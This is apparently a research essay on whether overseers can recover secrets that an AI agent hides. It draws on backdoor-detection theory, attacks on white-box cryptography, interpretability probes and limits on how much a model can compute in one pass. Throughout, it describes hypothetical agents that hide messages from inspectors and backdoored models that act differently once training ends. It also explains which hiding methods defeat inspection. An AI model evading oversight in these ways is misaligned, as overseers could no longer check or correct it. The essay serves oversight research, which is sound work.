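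A variant can also be constructed under an assumption about hash functions with no key, which is roughly that a program cannot produce many more inputs with the same hash than it could have stored in its advice. In this variant, however, checking a solution requires the x that the agent used. If the agent could not recognise a correct solution, the extractor only has to return something that the agent cannot tell apart from one. An overseer would have little use for this, since it needs a solution it can check for itself.

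The extracted solution may again differ from the one the agent used. Bitansky, Eizenstadt and Paneth ask whether someone could construct a version in which all solutions for a given output agree on some hidden property. An overseer who cares about the prefix 111 would need something like this.

### Watching the agent being trained

In the proof against extractors, someone chose the key s and wrote the program P in plain form before obfuscating it. An inspector with a full record of that work could read s from the record without analysing the obfuscated program. One ARC researcher, who does not claim to speak for the whole organisation, says ARC hopes to use a neural network's training in a similar way.

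When ARC estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, its rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. For one simple type of network, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does, at least when averaged over random weights. Trained weights are not random, so ARC plans to detect each new piece of structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator as advice.

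Suppose the model learns that certain compounds make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer. An overseer who doesn't know about the damage will approve a plan to sell these refrigerators. Under ARC's approach, the fact goes into the estimator's advice when the model learns it, so the estimated harm of selling the refrigerators includes the ozone damage. ARC thinks it would be "completely infeasible", for cryptographic reasons, to extract every such fact from the finished model, but that it is probably possible to do so during training. The overseer would then be "epistemically competitive" with the model. This is close to Christiano's requirement in *Towards formalizing universality* that an overseer be at least as well informed as the computation it oversees.

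A record of the intermediate steps could make recovery much easier. In the toy signature, the working values revealed the exponent one digit at a time. Similarly, someone who watches training sees one small change to the weights at a time, along with the previous weights and the data that caused the change.

But the inspector of the signature knew that only two operations were possible, and nobody has a comparable list of what a training step might add to a network. The ARC researcher admits that there is no complete catalogue of types of structure and no good way to encode them. The current best guess is that structure should be a compressed description, like the short program that generates AlphaZero. ARC doesn't yet fully understand "a single non-trivial problem of this type", and the researcher writes that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

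Paul Christiano had earlier suggested training the overseer jointly with the agent. The overseer would have access to the agent's internals, and training would shape those internals to help both do their jobs. If the overseer began to systematically misjudge which plans were risky, gradient descent would correct it. The overseer would learn to use the agent's knowledge directly, so nobody would have to write that knowledge down.

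Gradient descent can only correct mistakes that show up in the training signal. If the overseer approves O(111x) as a random string, nothing later will show that it was wrong. The overseer may have x available in the shared activations, but training doesn't reward it for looking there. The developer could add that reward by training on strings whose x is already known, but would then have to hope that the overseer also learned to find secrets that nobody had labelled.

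The main objection to using the training record is that it helps only if someone can understand each step. If a network has 10 billion weights and trains for a million steps, the record contains 10^16 changes to individual weights. This is the same difficulty as in premise 4, but with more data.

One response is to inspect the agent often enough that little changes between inspections. The developer could save copies of the agent at regular intervals and give an earlier copy much more computing time to help inspect later ones. If an inspection fails, the developer can search backwards for the last copy that the overseer understood and retrain from there. This works only if training changes the agent gradually, and a future training method might change it more abruptly.

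Small training steps can also add up to a secret that no single step contains. If training stored the number 200 at one stage and 213 at another, neither change would contain the toy private exponent, 413, but the agent could add the two and sign with the result. ARC similarly argues that checking neurons one at a time doesn't rule out deception, because a single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone and any deception would lie in how neurons interact.

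The training record may not contain the secret, either. If the training text includes an obfuscated program that somebody else wrote, and the network learns to run it, the developer has every weight update but not the plain version of the program, which is on its author's computer. The record also can't contain an x that the agent picks at random after training. At best it would show the inspector how the agent picks and stores such numbers. That would still be very useful, because x is so hard to find in a log of activations when the inspector doesn't know this.

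### Checking inputs at run time

A model that changes its behavior when an input contains the factors of RSA-2048 doesn't contain the factors itself, so the overseer cannot recover them in advance. But when the factors appear in an input, the overseer has them too and only needs to notice that the model is treating that input differently.

Finding a backdoor in advance can be infeasible even with full access to the model's weights. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes such a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering any input. However, an overseer who receives a suspicious input can make many small random changes to it and average the model's answers. If the model meets a certain smoothness condition, this can cancel the effect of the alteration.

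Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse detection at run time as a game between an attacker and a defender. They fix a class of functions that answer 0 or 1 to every n-bit input, such as all networks of a given size. The game then has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution of ordinary inputs and a function f from the class.
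2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a new random input, or f* and x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender gets the full description of the function and can test it on as many ordinary inputs as it has time for.

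The attacker has to choose f before learning the trigger, because otherwise defence can be impossible. Suppose each function returns 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger x* from the start, it could let f be the function that returns 1 on x*, and f* be one that returns 1 on some other random string. The two functions would differ only on those two strings. In either case the defender would see a function that returns 1 on one random string, together with an unrelated input on which it returns 0, so it could do no better than guess.

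With the trigger drawn at random in step 2, the outcome depends on the class's *VC dimension*, d. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. For example, functions that answer 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer to a single number, but they can't answer 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that, with unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of winning is

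max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore become nearly certain of winning only when ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender can win, for example, when d is 1,000 and ε is one in 10 million. The defender tests the function it received on about 2 million random inputs and uses the answers to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The chance that the sample includes an input on which f and f* disagree is at most one in five. If it doesn't include one, the answers are the same as f's, and a known prediction method will get f's answer to a random input wrong at most about once in 2,000 times. The trigger counts as a random input because the attacker had to choose f before the trigger was drawn.

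The defender repeats this a few thousand times with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's actual output, the defender concludes that it received the trigger. With these numbers, the defender wins more than 99.8% of the time.

The attacker wins if it is allowed an ε of about 1/d. It chooses d inputs to which the class can assign any combination of answers, makes them the only ordinary inputs, and gives each a random answer. It then inserts the backdoor by flipping the answer on x*. The result is another random set of answers, so the defender cannot tell whether a backdoor was inserted.

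According to ARC, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. A trigger for a network with 10 billion parameters would therefore have to be much rarer than one in 10 billion ordinary inputs. ARC argues that this is reasonable to assume of a model that behaves well only during training, because more frequent bad behaviour would show up in the training data, and training would remove it.

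The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time, but a faster learning algorithm can sometimes replace it. A class of functions is *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable, meaning that a polynomial-time defender can win with high confidence once ε is small enough.

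The converse is false. The counterexample is a class of unrelated random functions. Nobody can learn one efficiently from examples, but any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* to choose and the defender is safe.

Decision trees are a more natural case where defence is easier than learning. A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it tests next, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. When ordinary inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the bits the tree tests before it answers, and flag the input if there are too many.

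For example, suppose f has 1,000 leaves and f* disagrees with it on at most one in 2^60 inputs. Any input that matches x* on every bit the two trees test gets the same two answers as x*, so the trees disagree on it too. If each tree tested fewer than 30 bits of x*, more than one in 2^60 inputs would match, so at least one tree must test 30 or more. That tree is almost certainly f*, because a random input has less than a one in a million chance of reaching a leaf that deep in f.

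Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind *mechanistic*, because it uses the way the function computes its answer. It takes no longer than running the tree once, and of all their defences, it comes closest to reading a model's activations. But they also describe an obstacle that Thomas Read found to extending it. Read constructed a logical formula with a backdoor that responds to exactly one input, in which every gate (a single AND or OR) receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A defender therefore can't find the trigger by looking for a gate that receives an unusual combination of inputs. No single gate computes the rare condition, so the defender might have to rewrite the formula before the backdoor became visible.

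iO sets a limit on efficient defence. If iO and one-way functions exist, Christiano and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing when the class contains all circuits of polynomial size. Their attacker starts with a pseudorandom function that gives a random-looking bit for each input, and obfuscates it to make f. After learning x*, the attacker punctures the key at x*, writes in the wrong bit for that input, and obfuscates the result to make f*.

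The proof is much like the one against extractors. It uses a third function that has the punctured key and the correct bit at x* hardcoded. This function behaves exactly like f, so indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) prevents the defender from distinguishing the two. The defender also can't distinguish the third function from f*, because the correct bit at x* looks random without the full key. So even with the trigger and all the code, the defender can't tell whether the answer is right.

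If the defender had the original key, it could compute the correct bit and compare. Christiano and colleagues see this as a reason to study games in which the defender, like a developer who watches training, knows something about how the attacker made the function. They also ask whether efficient defence is possible for circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Nobody can learn these circuits efficiently if RSA encryption with exponent 3 is hard to undo, but defending them may still be possible.

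The random trigger is the least realistic part of the game. A model that checks for signs that training has ended responds to whatever its reasoning identifies as a sign, such as the factors of RSA-2048, rather than to a random input. The voting defence retrains on samples that probably miss the trigger, and ARC doubts that this would help against such a model, because a new model trained in the same way might learn the same behaviour. ARC is more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might detect the reasoning when it becomes active, but it has few examples of them.

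A defender might do better with labelled examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the defender receives such examples and has to reconstruct the test that separates the two kinds of input. White-box access helps with part of this by showing the defender the attacked model's design and size. The test runs inside that model, so another model of the same design and size can also represent it. For one family of tests, labels from an existing method of reconstructing triggers were good enough up to moderate complexity, although more complex tests required more samples.

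But white-box access doesn't by itself supply the examples, and an attacker can make them hard to get by using a rare or obfuscated trigger. In practice, defenders get them by trying to provoke bad behaviour or by investigating incidents. If a model's trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, attempts to provoke the behaviour would fail until someone factored the number, so the first example might well come from an incident.

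## How keys have been recovered from software built to hide them

Provably secure obfuscation is far too slow to use, but companies that sell films and music online have long wanted a practical substitute. A film service sends its customers encrypted files and a player that decrypts them. The player needs the key, and a customer who extracts it can publish it. *White-box cryptography* tries to prevent this by building the key into the cipher's code so that even someone who has all the code and fully controls the computer can't extract it. The customer has the same access as the inspector in premise 4, so attacks on these programs test that premise in practice.

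### A cipher made of scrambled tables

Chow, Eisen and colleagues described the first design for software that hides an AES key in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* (2002). AES is the cipher with a 16-byte key that Kocher and colleagues attacked on a smart card. Chow, Eisen and colleagues write that an ordinary AES program has no security at all on a hostile computer, because a debugger can show the key while the program uses it.

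A perfect white-box program would be a single table listing the cipher's output for every possible input. Nobody could learn more from this table than from running the cipher, but the table would take up about 5.4 × 10^39 bytes. Chow and colleagues instead split the cipher into thousands of small tables and scrambled the values that pass between them.

A toy cipher on single digits shows how this works. It adds a secret digit, 3, to its input and keeps the last digit, then multiplies by 3, which is a public step, and again keeps the last digit. Written as a table, the first step turns the inputs 0 to 9 into 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, 1, 2, and anyone can read off the secret. To hide it, the designer picks a random scramble that replaces the digits 0 to 9 with 6, 2, 9, 4, 7, 0, 5, 1, 8, 3, and applies it to the first table's outputs, which become 4, 7, 0, 5, 1, 8, 3, 6, 2, 9. The designer also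 rewrites the second table to expect scrambled digits, so that it reads 5, 1, 3, 7, 9, 8, 0, 2, 4, 6. The first table now turns the input 1 into 7, and the second turns 7 into 2. The plain cipher gives the same answer, since 1 + 3 = 4 and 4 × 3 = 12, whose last digit is 2.

The first scrambled table reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the ten possible secrets could have produced it under some scramble. But the two tables together turn 0 into 9, which reveals that the secret is 3, the only digit that gives a 9 when multiplied by 3. Chow and colleagues therefore recommended scrambling the cipher's first input and last output as well, and having other parts of the player undo these *external encodings*.

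Chow and colleagues' AES program needs 770,048 bytes of tables and 3,104 lookups for each block of data, compared with 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations for a standard fast version. They conjectured that no perfect long-term defence exists, and aimed only for theirs to last until the next software update.

They also counted how many combinations of scrambles could have produced a given table. The count was about 2^48 for the weakest type, which they estimated a computer of the time could search in three days, and about 2^546 for the strongest. They warned that these counts mean little if an attack can bypass most of the search.

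### Cancelling the key to find the scramble

*Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi, 2005) presents such an attack. It starts from the same weakness as in the toy cipher, where tables that reveal nothing obvious individually can reveal a lot in combination.

The attackers treated part of one AES round as a sealed box that takes in four scrambled bytes and outputs four more. If an attacker varies one input byte and holds the other three fixed, each output byte is a scrambled sum of a part that depends on the varied byte and the key, and a constant set by the fixed bytes. Changing a fixed byte changes only the constant. The attacker can therefore run the box backwards with the original fixed bytes, then forwards with the changed one, and the part that depends on the key cancels out. The result is a table showing how a scrambled output byte changes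 when a constant is added to the value under the scrambling.

Suppose the constant in the toy cipher went up by 1. The table then turns the scrambled form of each digit into the scrambled form of the next, so 6 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 9. Following this chain gives 6, 2, 9, 4, 7, 0, 5, 1, 8, 3, which is the designer's scramble. The attacker only has to work out where the scramble starts and how large the step was.

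AES combines bytes by XOR (which outputs a 1 wherever two bits differ) instead of ordinary addition, but the same idea works. It leaves the attacker with a much simpler unknown scramble, in which each output bit is an XOR of some input bits and perhaps a constant. Billet and colleagues find most of this scramble by solving linear equations. They guess the rest and test each guess by undoing AES's published table, because a wrong guess gives a result that lacks this XOR form. The scrambles at the end of one round and the start of the next cancel, which leaves the bytes of the key.

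Billet and colleagues give the attack's total work as 3 × 2^28 steps, or about 800 million, and tested its main parts on a computer. They were cautious about what the attack proved, since parts of it depend on details of AES. They saw evidence that building a strong white-box cipher was not easy, but none that it was impossible.

Later designs were broken too. *White-Box Cryptography* (Alpirez Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) lists a 2009 design for AES, broken in 2012 by an attack of 2^32 steps, and an improved 2005 design for the older cipher DES, broken in 2007 by an attack of only 2^14 steps. All the published designs for standard ciphers had been broken, at least in theory.

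However, these attackers had to know what kind of scramble the designer had used and which tables carried out which part of the cipher. Companies therefore kept their designs secret. An attacker with only the finished program first had to reverse-engineer it by hand, which could take an expert a long time.

### Recovering a key without understanding the code

*Differential computation analysis* removes most of that work. It adapts the attack that Kocher and colleagues made on the smart card, with a record of the program's memory use in place of power readings. Alpirez Bock and colleagues describe the steps:

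1. Run the program once, record every memory access, and plot the record. As in the power graph of triple DES, repeated patterns usually show which cipher is running. AES with a 16-byte key has ten rounds.
2. Run the program many times on different known inputs, and record one kind of data each time, such as the bytes it writes to working memory. Store each record as a string of zeros and ones.
3. Analyse the records in the same way as the power readings. For each guess at a key byte, predict one bit of an intermediate value, sort the records by that bit and compare the averages. Repeat this for other bits of the intermediate value, and pick the guess with the largest difference.

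In 100 runs of an AES program that did not scramble its intermediate values, the right key guess gave a difference of 1, meaning that the predicted bit, or its opposite, appeared at the same place in every record. Wrong guesses gave differences below 0.3.

The attack works even on values that the program stores only in scrambled form, because most designs scramble just four bits at a time. Four bits have sixteen possible values. The bit that the inspector predicts is 1 for eight of them, and any one bit of the scrambled value is also 1 for eight. To hide the predicted bit completely, these two groups of eight must have exactly four values in common. If they have five in common, the scrambled bit is 1 in five of the eight cases where the predicted bit is 1, and in three of the eight where it is 0, so the scrambled bit's average differs by 0.25 between the two cases. A random scramble produces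 an overlap of exactly four only about 38% of the time, and when it does, the inspector can try other bits.

Designers could scramble eight bits at a time, but the tables would be much larger. XORing two scrambled bytes requires a 65,536-byte table, compared with 128 bytes for two scrambled half-bytes, and a cipher needs many such tables. Chow and colleagues also mixed bits together across larger blocks. Used alone, this mixing can defeat the basic attack, but Alpirez Bock and colleagues developed a more general version that succeeds regardless of the mixing.

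The basic attack recovered keys from programs that others had published as challenges. One was a DES program from 2007 that went unsolved for five years, until two people solved it independently. The attack needed 65 runs of the program and took less than an hour, including the download. Two other challenges, which did not scramble their intermediate values, needed 16 runs each. A more elaborate AES design needed about 500 runs, which a laptop recorded in 200 seconds and analysed in less than 30.

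The inspector therefore needs the name of the cipher, many runs with the same key, and either the inputs or the outputs in plain form, but doesn't need to know what any part of the code does. Recovering a key turned out to take much less skill than the earlier attacks had suggested. Philippe Teuwen, one of the attack's inventors, recalls in his slides that white-box cryptography looked "full of math I don't understand", but that he knew something about attacks on hardware (Teuwen 2019).

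The attack failed on a challenge from 2013. Its designer had added external encodings to an AES program but left them out of the published code, so the attackers knew neither the real inputs nor the real outputs and could not predict any intermediate value. Alpirez Bock and colleagues eventually recovered the key with an algebraic attack, but only after what they call a "painful de-obfuscation". Others had already solved the challenge without recovering the key, by turning the encryption program into one that decrypts.

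### The WhibOx contests

These challenges were a small and perhaps unrepresentative sample. The WhibOx contests, held alongside the cryptographic hardware conference CHES, provided a larger one. In WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge*, anyone could submit a program that ran AES with a hidden key, and anyone else could try to extract the key. Entrants could stay anonymous and did not have to explain their designs, so a company could test a secret method without disclosing it.

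| Year | Algorithm | Entries | Longest survival | Never broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 28 days | 0 |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 51 days | 0 |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | 2 days at most | 0 |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Almost 5 days | 0 |

*Security Assessment of White-Box Design Submissions of the CHES 2017 CTF Challenge* (Alpirez Bock and Treff, 2020) reports that attackers broke most of the 2017 entries within a few hours. The winning entry lasted 28 days according to WhibOx, or 29 according to the organisers' slides. The numbers for the later contests are less certain because they come from an encyclopedia article, *White box cryptography*. According to the article, three of the 2019 entries were unbroken when the contest ended, but attackers broke them 51 days after publication. As of July 2026, WhibOx listed the 2024 contest as its latest.

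ECDSA, the target since 2021, is a widely used signature scheme, and it has a weakness that is hard to protect on a hostile computer. The signer picks a new secret number for each signature. A signature contains a number r, which depends only on this one-time number, and a number s, which is

s = (hash of the message + r × private key) / one-time number.

Suppose the private key is 7, the one-time number is 5 and r is 3. A message with hash 4 gets s = (4 + 21) / 5 = 5, and one with hash 9 gets s = (9 + 21) / 5 = 6. (Real ECDSA keeps only remainders on division by a huge prime, but that makes no difference here.) The hashes differ by 5 and the values of s differ by 1, so someone who sees both signatures can compute the one-time number as 5 / 1 = 5. The private key is then (5 × 5 − 4) / 3 = 7.

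A signer must therefore never use a one-time number twice. But Bos and Michiels, who helped develop differential computation analysis, point out that an attacker who controls the computer can switch off its source of randomness. If the program instead calculates the one-time number from the message, the attacker can try to change the message after that step. An overseer who runs the agent has the same control over the computer.

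### How far the record carries over to other agents

*Exploiting Linearity in White-Box AES* states that, to its authors' knowledge, every published white-box AES scheme has been broken. Constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) from well-studied assumptions have not been broken, but they are too slow to use. So there is no publicly known way to hide an AES or ECDSA key in a practical program from a determined inspector. Some company may have a better design that it never entered in a contest, but sellers of white-box products also rely on frequent updates, which suggests that they don't expect any one version to stay secure for long.

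Updates are less useful to an agent than to a broadcaster. A football match loses most of its value when it ends, so a broadcaster may only need a key to stay secret for a day. But an overseer can keep a copy of the agent and withhold the agent's score until the inspection is finished, even if it takes 51 days.

In other respects, the agent's task is easier than the designers' was. Their programs usually had to produce standard AES or valid ECDSA signatures because other people's software had to accept the output. That is why Alpirez Bock and colleagues consider a cipher with unknown encodings at both ends to be of limited practical use. An agent that writes messages for a copy of itself can use such encodings, since the copy can undo them. The 2013 challenge showed that they are enough to stop the automatic attack.

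The statistical attack also has the same limit as the one on the smart card, since an agent that picks a new x for every string gives the inspector only one run per x. Restoring the agent's saved state and rerunning it doesn't help, because the rerun produces an identical record.

The largest difference is that the inspectors knew which cipher was running. The contest rules specified it, and in the earlier challenges they could recognise it by counting rounds. As with the toy signature, they therefore knew which values to look for. If a neural network has learned its own way of hiding a message, its inspector has no published algorithm to go by and may not know that the network has a key.

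## What an inspector of a neural network would have to do

A white-box AES program computes AES and nothing else. A language model that had learned to hash would do it with weights that may also help it write poems and summarise contracts. Suppose such an agent picks an x and outputs O(111x). To recover x from the network, the inspector would have to:

1. record the activations from every forward pass in which the agent might have held x
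2. find the part of the network that does the hashing
3. learn how that part encodes numbers
4. read off candidates for x
5. test the candidates by hashing them.

A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. A language model does one forward pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

### From a recording to a tested candidate

An inspector can record a model's activations without understanding them, but needs enough storage. If a model has 100 layers and each passes 8,192 16-bit numbers to the next, one token produces about 1.6 megabytes of activations, and a task of 100,000 tokens produces about 160 gigabytes. Recomputing the activations later would save space, but the second run may not match the first. Pai and Xian (2026) note in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* that servers running compressed models can give different results on identical runs,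 even with deliberate randomness turned off. A small difference could lead the agent to pick a different x.

Finding the right part of the network is harder. Attackers of white-box ciphers could recognise AES by its ten repeated rounds. In a standard language model every layer has its own weights, so the network might learn to do each round differently, and the inspector might see no repetition. The inspector could switch off parts of the network one at a time to see which ones change the hash. But an error in reading the question would change the hash as completely as an error in hashing, so the parts that do either would look equally important. To distinguish them, the inspector would have to repeat the test on tasks that need the same reading but no hashing.

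The third step, learning the encoding, may be the hardest. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) reverse-engineers a small network that had learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. The network turned each number into angles and combined their sines and cosines.

A clock face illustrates the idea for remainders on division by 12. Seven o'clock is at 210 degrees and eight o'clock is at 240. The network stores 7 as a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of −0.5, and 8 as a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The standard formulas for adding angles then give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which is 90 degrees, or three o'clock. This matches the remainder of 3 when 7 + 8 = 15 is divided by 12. An inspector who searched these activations for 7, 8 or their binary digits would not find them.

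An inspector of a large model might have none of the advantages that Nanda and colleagues had. They had chosen the task, knew the right answer for every pair of numbers, and studied a one-layer network that performed only that task.

The last two steps are easier, because the inspector's reading of x doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose they can read each of its 128 bits correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. They get all the bits right only 28% of the time, but they can also try every string that differs from their reading in up to three places. There are about 350,000 strings to try, including the reading itself, and x is among them 96% of the time. Hashing them all takes a computer well under a second.

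At 90% accuracy per bit, a typical reading has about 13 errors, and trying every possible correction takes more than 10^17 hashes. That would be a major computing project, though it requires far fewer than 2^128 hashes.

### Secrets with no test

A *checkable secret* is one for which anyone can test a candidate with little computation. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) notes that hashing an entire novel is practically instantaneous and that an attacker with a table of hashed words can easily undo the hash of a single word. If x were an English word, the overseer could find it without inspecting the network.

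An inspector can also check candidate private keys and some candidate passwords. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a model that denies having a hidden goal unless the questioner supplies a certain password. An inspector can test a candidate password by typing it in.

Because candidates are easy to test, the inspector also doesn't have to trust their source. The candidates could come from an unreliable tool or from another AI system that might be lying, since a wrong candidate fails the test whoever proposed it.

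Hidden meanings usually have no such test. The FAR.AI model's goal was to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question. An inspector who noticed the pattern could confirm it by asking more physics questions. But if they suspected that the word was a signal to another AI system, they could not calculate from the word alone whether it was a signal or what it meant.

Coded text has the same problem when the key is as long as the message. The letters XQJT could then stand for HELP, WAIT or any other four-letter word, each under a different key, and the inspector cannot tell from the text which is right. If the agent uses one short key for many long messages, the inspector can test a key by checking whether it turns them all into sensible English, which a wrong key is very unlikely to do. This test works only if the inspector knows roughly what kind of code to look for.

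The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as an open research problem in *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of its research agenda. AISI considers a model that can sometimes be induced to translate its coded reasoning into plain language. Many of the translations might be false accusations, and AISI asks how an investigator could filter them out. With a hash, the investigator could check a proposed input just by running the function.

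### Probes and keys that never change

A common way to read activations is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some fact from them. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained probes to predict whether a model needed a tool, such as a calculator, to complete a task. They had each model attempt 900 tasks without tools and labelled each task by whether the model succeeded. The probe then learned a weighted sum of activations that separated the two groups.

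The probes were tested on 2,250 new tasks. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probes ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

Training a probe to read a bit requires examples of both values, and a fixed key doesn't provide them. Suppose the inspector wants to know the fifth bit of the agent's private key, and the bit is 1, so it is 1 in every recording. A probe that always outputs 1 is never wrong, even though it doesn't use the activations. The inspector would also have to know the bit already to label the recordings.

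One could try to get around this by training copies of the agent with different known keys. The probe could then learn from the copies how such an agent stores a key. But the probe would work on the original only if the original stores its key in the same way.

The overseer has a better chance of recovering x if the agent picks a new one each time. In Arbital's first example, the agent willingly reveals its x, so the overseer could collect thousands of recordings, each labelled with the right x, and use them to train a probe that finds x when the agent withholds it. But an agent with something to hide might store x differently on those occasions.

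An inspector can also recover a fixed key indirectly, from values that depend on both the key and the input. For example, given a message m, the toy signer computes m³ if the second binary digit of its exponent is 1, and goes straight from m² to m⁴ if that digit is 0.

The inspector doesn't know the second digit but can calculate the remainders of both m³ and m⁴ for any message. The inspector has the agent sign a few thousand messages and trains two probes, one to predict whether the remainder of m³ is odd and one to do the same for m⁴. For the message 2790, the remainders are 296 and 1425, so the labels are "even" and "odd".

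The inspector then tests both probes on 1,000 new messages. A useless probe should be right 500 times, give or take 16. If the probe for m³ is right 900 times and the other is right 510 times, the second digit is almost certainly 1, and the inspector can move on to the third. A real exponent has about 2,000 binary digits, so recovering all of them this way would take about 4,000 probes.

This is differential computation analysis with a trained probe in place of a fixed location in memory, so the inspector again has to guess the algorithm. If the network uses a separate exponent for each prime, as GnuPG did, it never computes the remainder of m³ on division by 3233, and both probes fail. The probes also have to be simple, because a powerful enough probe could find m in the activations and compute m³ itself, and the inspector would then learn nothing about the key from its success.

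### Whether networks compute hashes at all

All this assumes that the network does the hashing itself. The evidence so far suggests that current language models mostly don't.

Sun and colleagues included hashing among their tasks. They expected that a model might have memorised the MD5 hash of "hello", since MD5 is old and its hashes of common words appear all over the internet. They did not expect any model to compute the hash of a new string without a tool. Across all the tasks, which also included arithmetic and tracing code, the models solved only 15.5% of the hard ones without tools. These were open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and the largest current models might do better.

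A network that hashed internally would have to fit a long chain of steps into one forward pass. SHA-256 has 64 rounds, and each needs the result of the one before. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result can return to the first layer only through a token that the model writes. If the chain is too long for one pass, the model has to write part of the calculation in its text.

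*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how much a model can do between readable tokens. A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that passes through no readable text. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a machine can add both pairs at once and then add the two sums. The paper calculates an upper bound of 11,662 steps for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

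Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refine the measure and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers each layer passes on for each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 100 layers, a d of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600.

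SHA-256 needs far fewer steps than that. Sheffield and colleagues count any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step, and SHA-256 works on 32-bit numbers. By a rough count, each round adds three steps to the longest chain, so the whole hash takes about 200.

But the network's 8,600 steps can't be arranged freely to compute the hash, because more than half of the 86 steps in each layer go into adding up thousands of products, whatever the network is computing. The limit is much tighter when counted in layers. If each of the hash's 64 rounds took two layers, the hash would need 128 layers, and this model has only 100. A round may need more than two layers, because it involves several additions of 32-bit numbers, with carries, as well as operations on individual bits.

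AISI takes a similar view of the related task of hiding messages. It says that strong cryptographic methods for this usually need circuits much deeper than a language model's internal computation, and that training might not favour such circuits even if a network could learn them.

Training might also fail to find a way to hash, even if one fits in the network. Changing one bit of a hash function's input changes about half the bits of its output, and transformers learn such sensitive functions badly. The simplest example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, so changing any bit changes the answer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) cites research that found transformers can represent parity on long inputs only with very finely balanced weights, which training rarely finds. The problem is much smaller if the model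 writes out intermediate steps.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) goes further and proves that parity is unlearnable for long enough inputs. The proof concerns inputs for which changing any single bit leaves the answer the same. A transformer with random initial weights almost surely has a significant number of these inputs, while parity has none. If each output bit of a hash behaves like a coin toss, that bit has on average one such input among all 2^n strings of n bits, so the same obstacle probably applies to hashing. But the proof covers only sufficiently long inputs, so it doesn't settle the matter for a 128-bit x.

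Other designs could do more computation between readable steps. Google's DiffusionGemma produces text by revising a draft over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 steps if the intermediate states are unreadable and 23,571 if they are readable, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding ordinary model. A model that reasoned in activations instead of words could also chain many passes together with no readable text between them.

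The leading commercial models don't seem to have gone that far. Sheffield and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. They think Astra could still be two or three times deeper than OpenAI's previous models. They also report that its written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor, though the cause is unclear.

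### Secrets that pass through the logs

A model that can't compute a hash in one pass can still do it by writing out the steps. Pai and Xian, of the software vendor LeanMCP, had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5 hashes this way. MD5 has 64 rounds, like SHA-256, and updates four 32-bit numbers in each. Separate tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them 196 times in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one call to the next.

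A model that made a mistake in 1% of its steps would complete all 196 correctly only about 14% of the time. On the better of two hosting services, 34 runs produced a hash, and 21 of those hashes were correct. Another 71 runs produced no hash, though some were development runs the researchers aborted. In a harder version, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and did the arithmetic in its own written reasoning. Pai and Xian report that the pair could still compute the hash.

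The model succeeded far less often when the researchers removed its earlier reasoning between steps. It was evidently using that text as working memory.

An overseer who has the logs of such a run does not need the activations. The first tool call contains the message in plain text, so the overseer can copy it and hash it. Later calls contain the four changing numbers in decimal.

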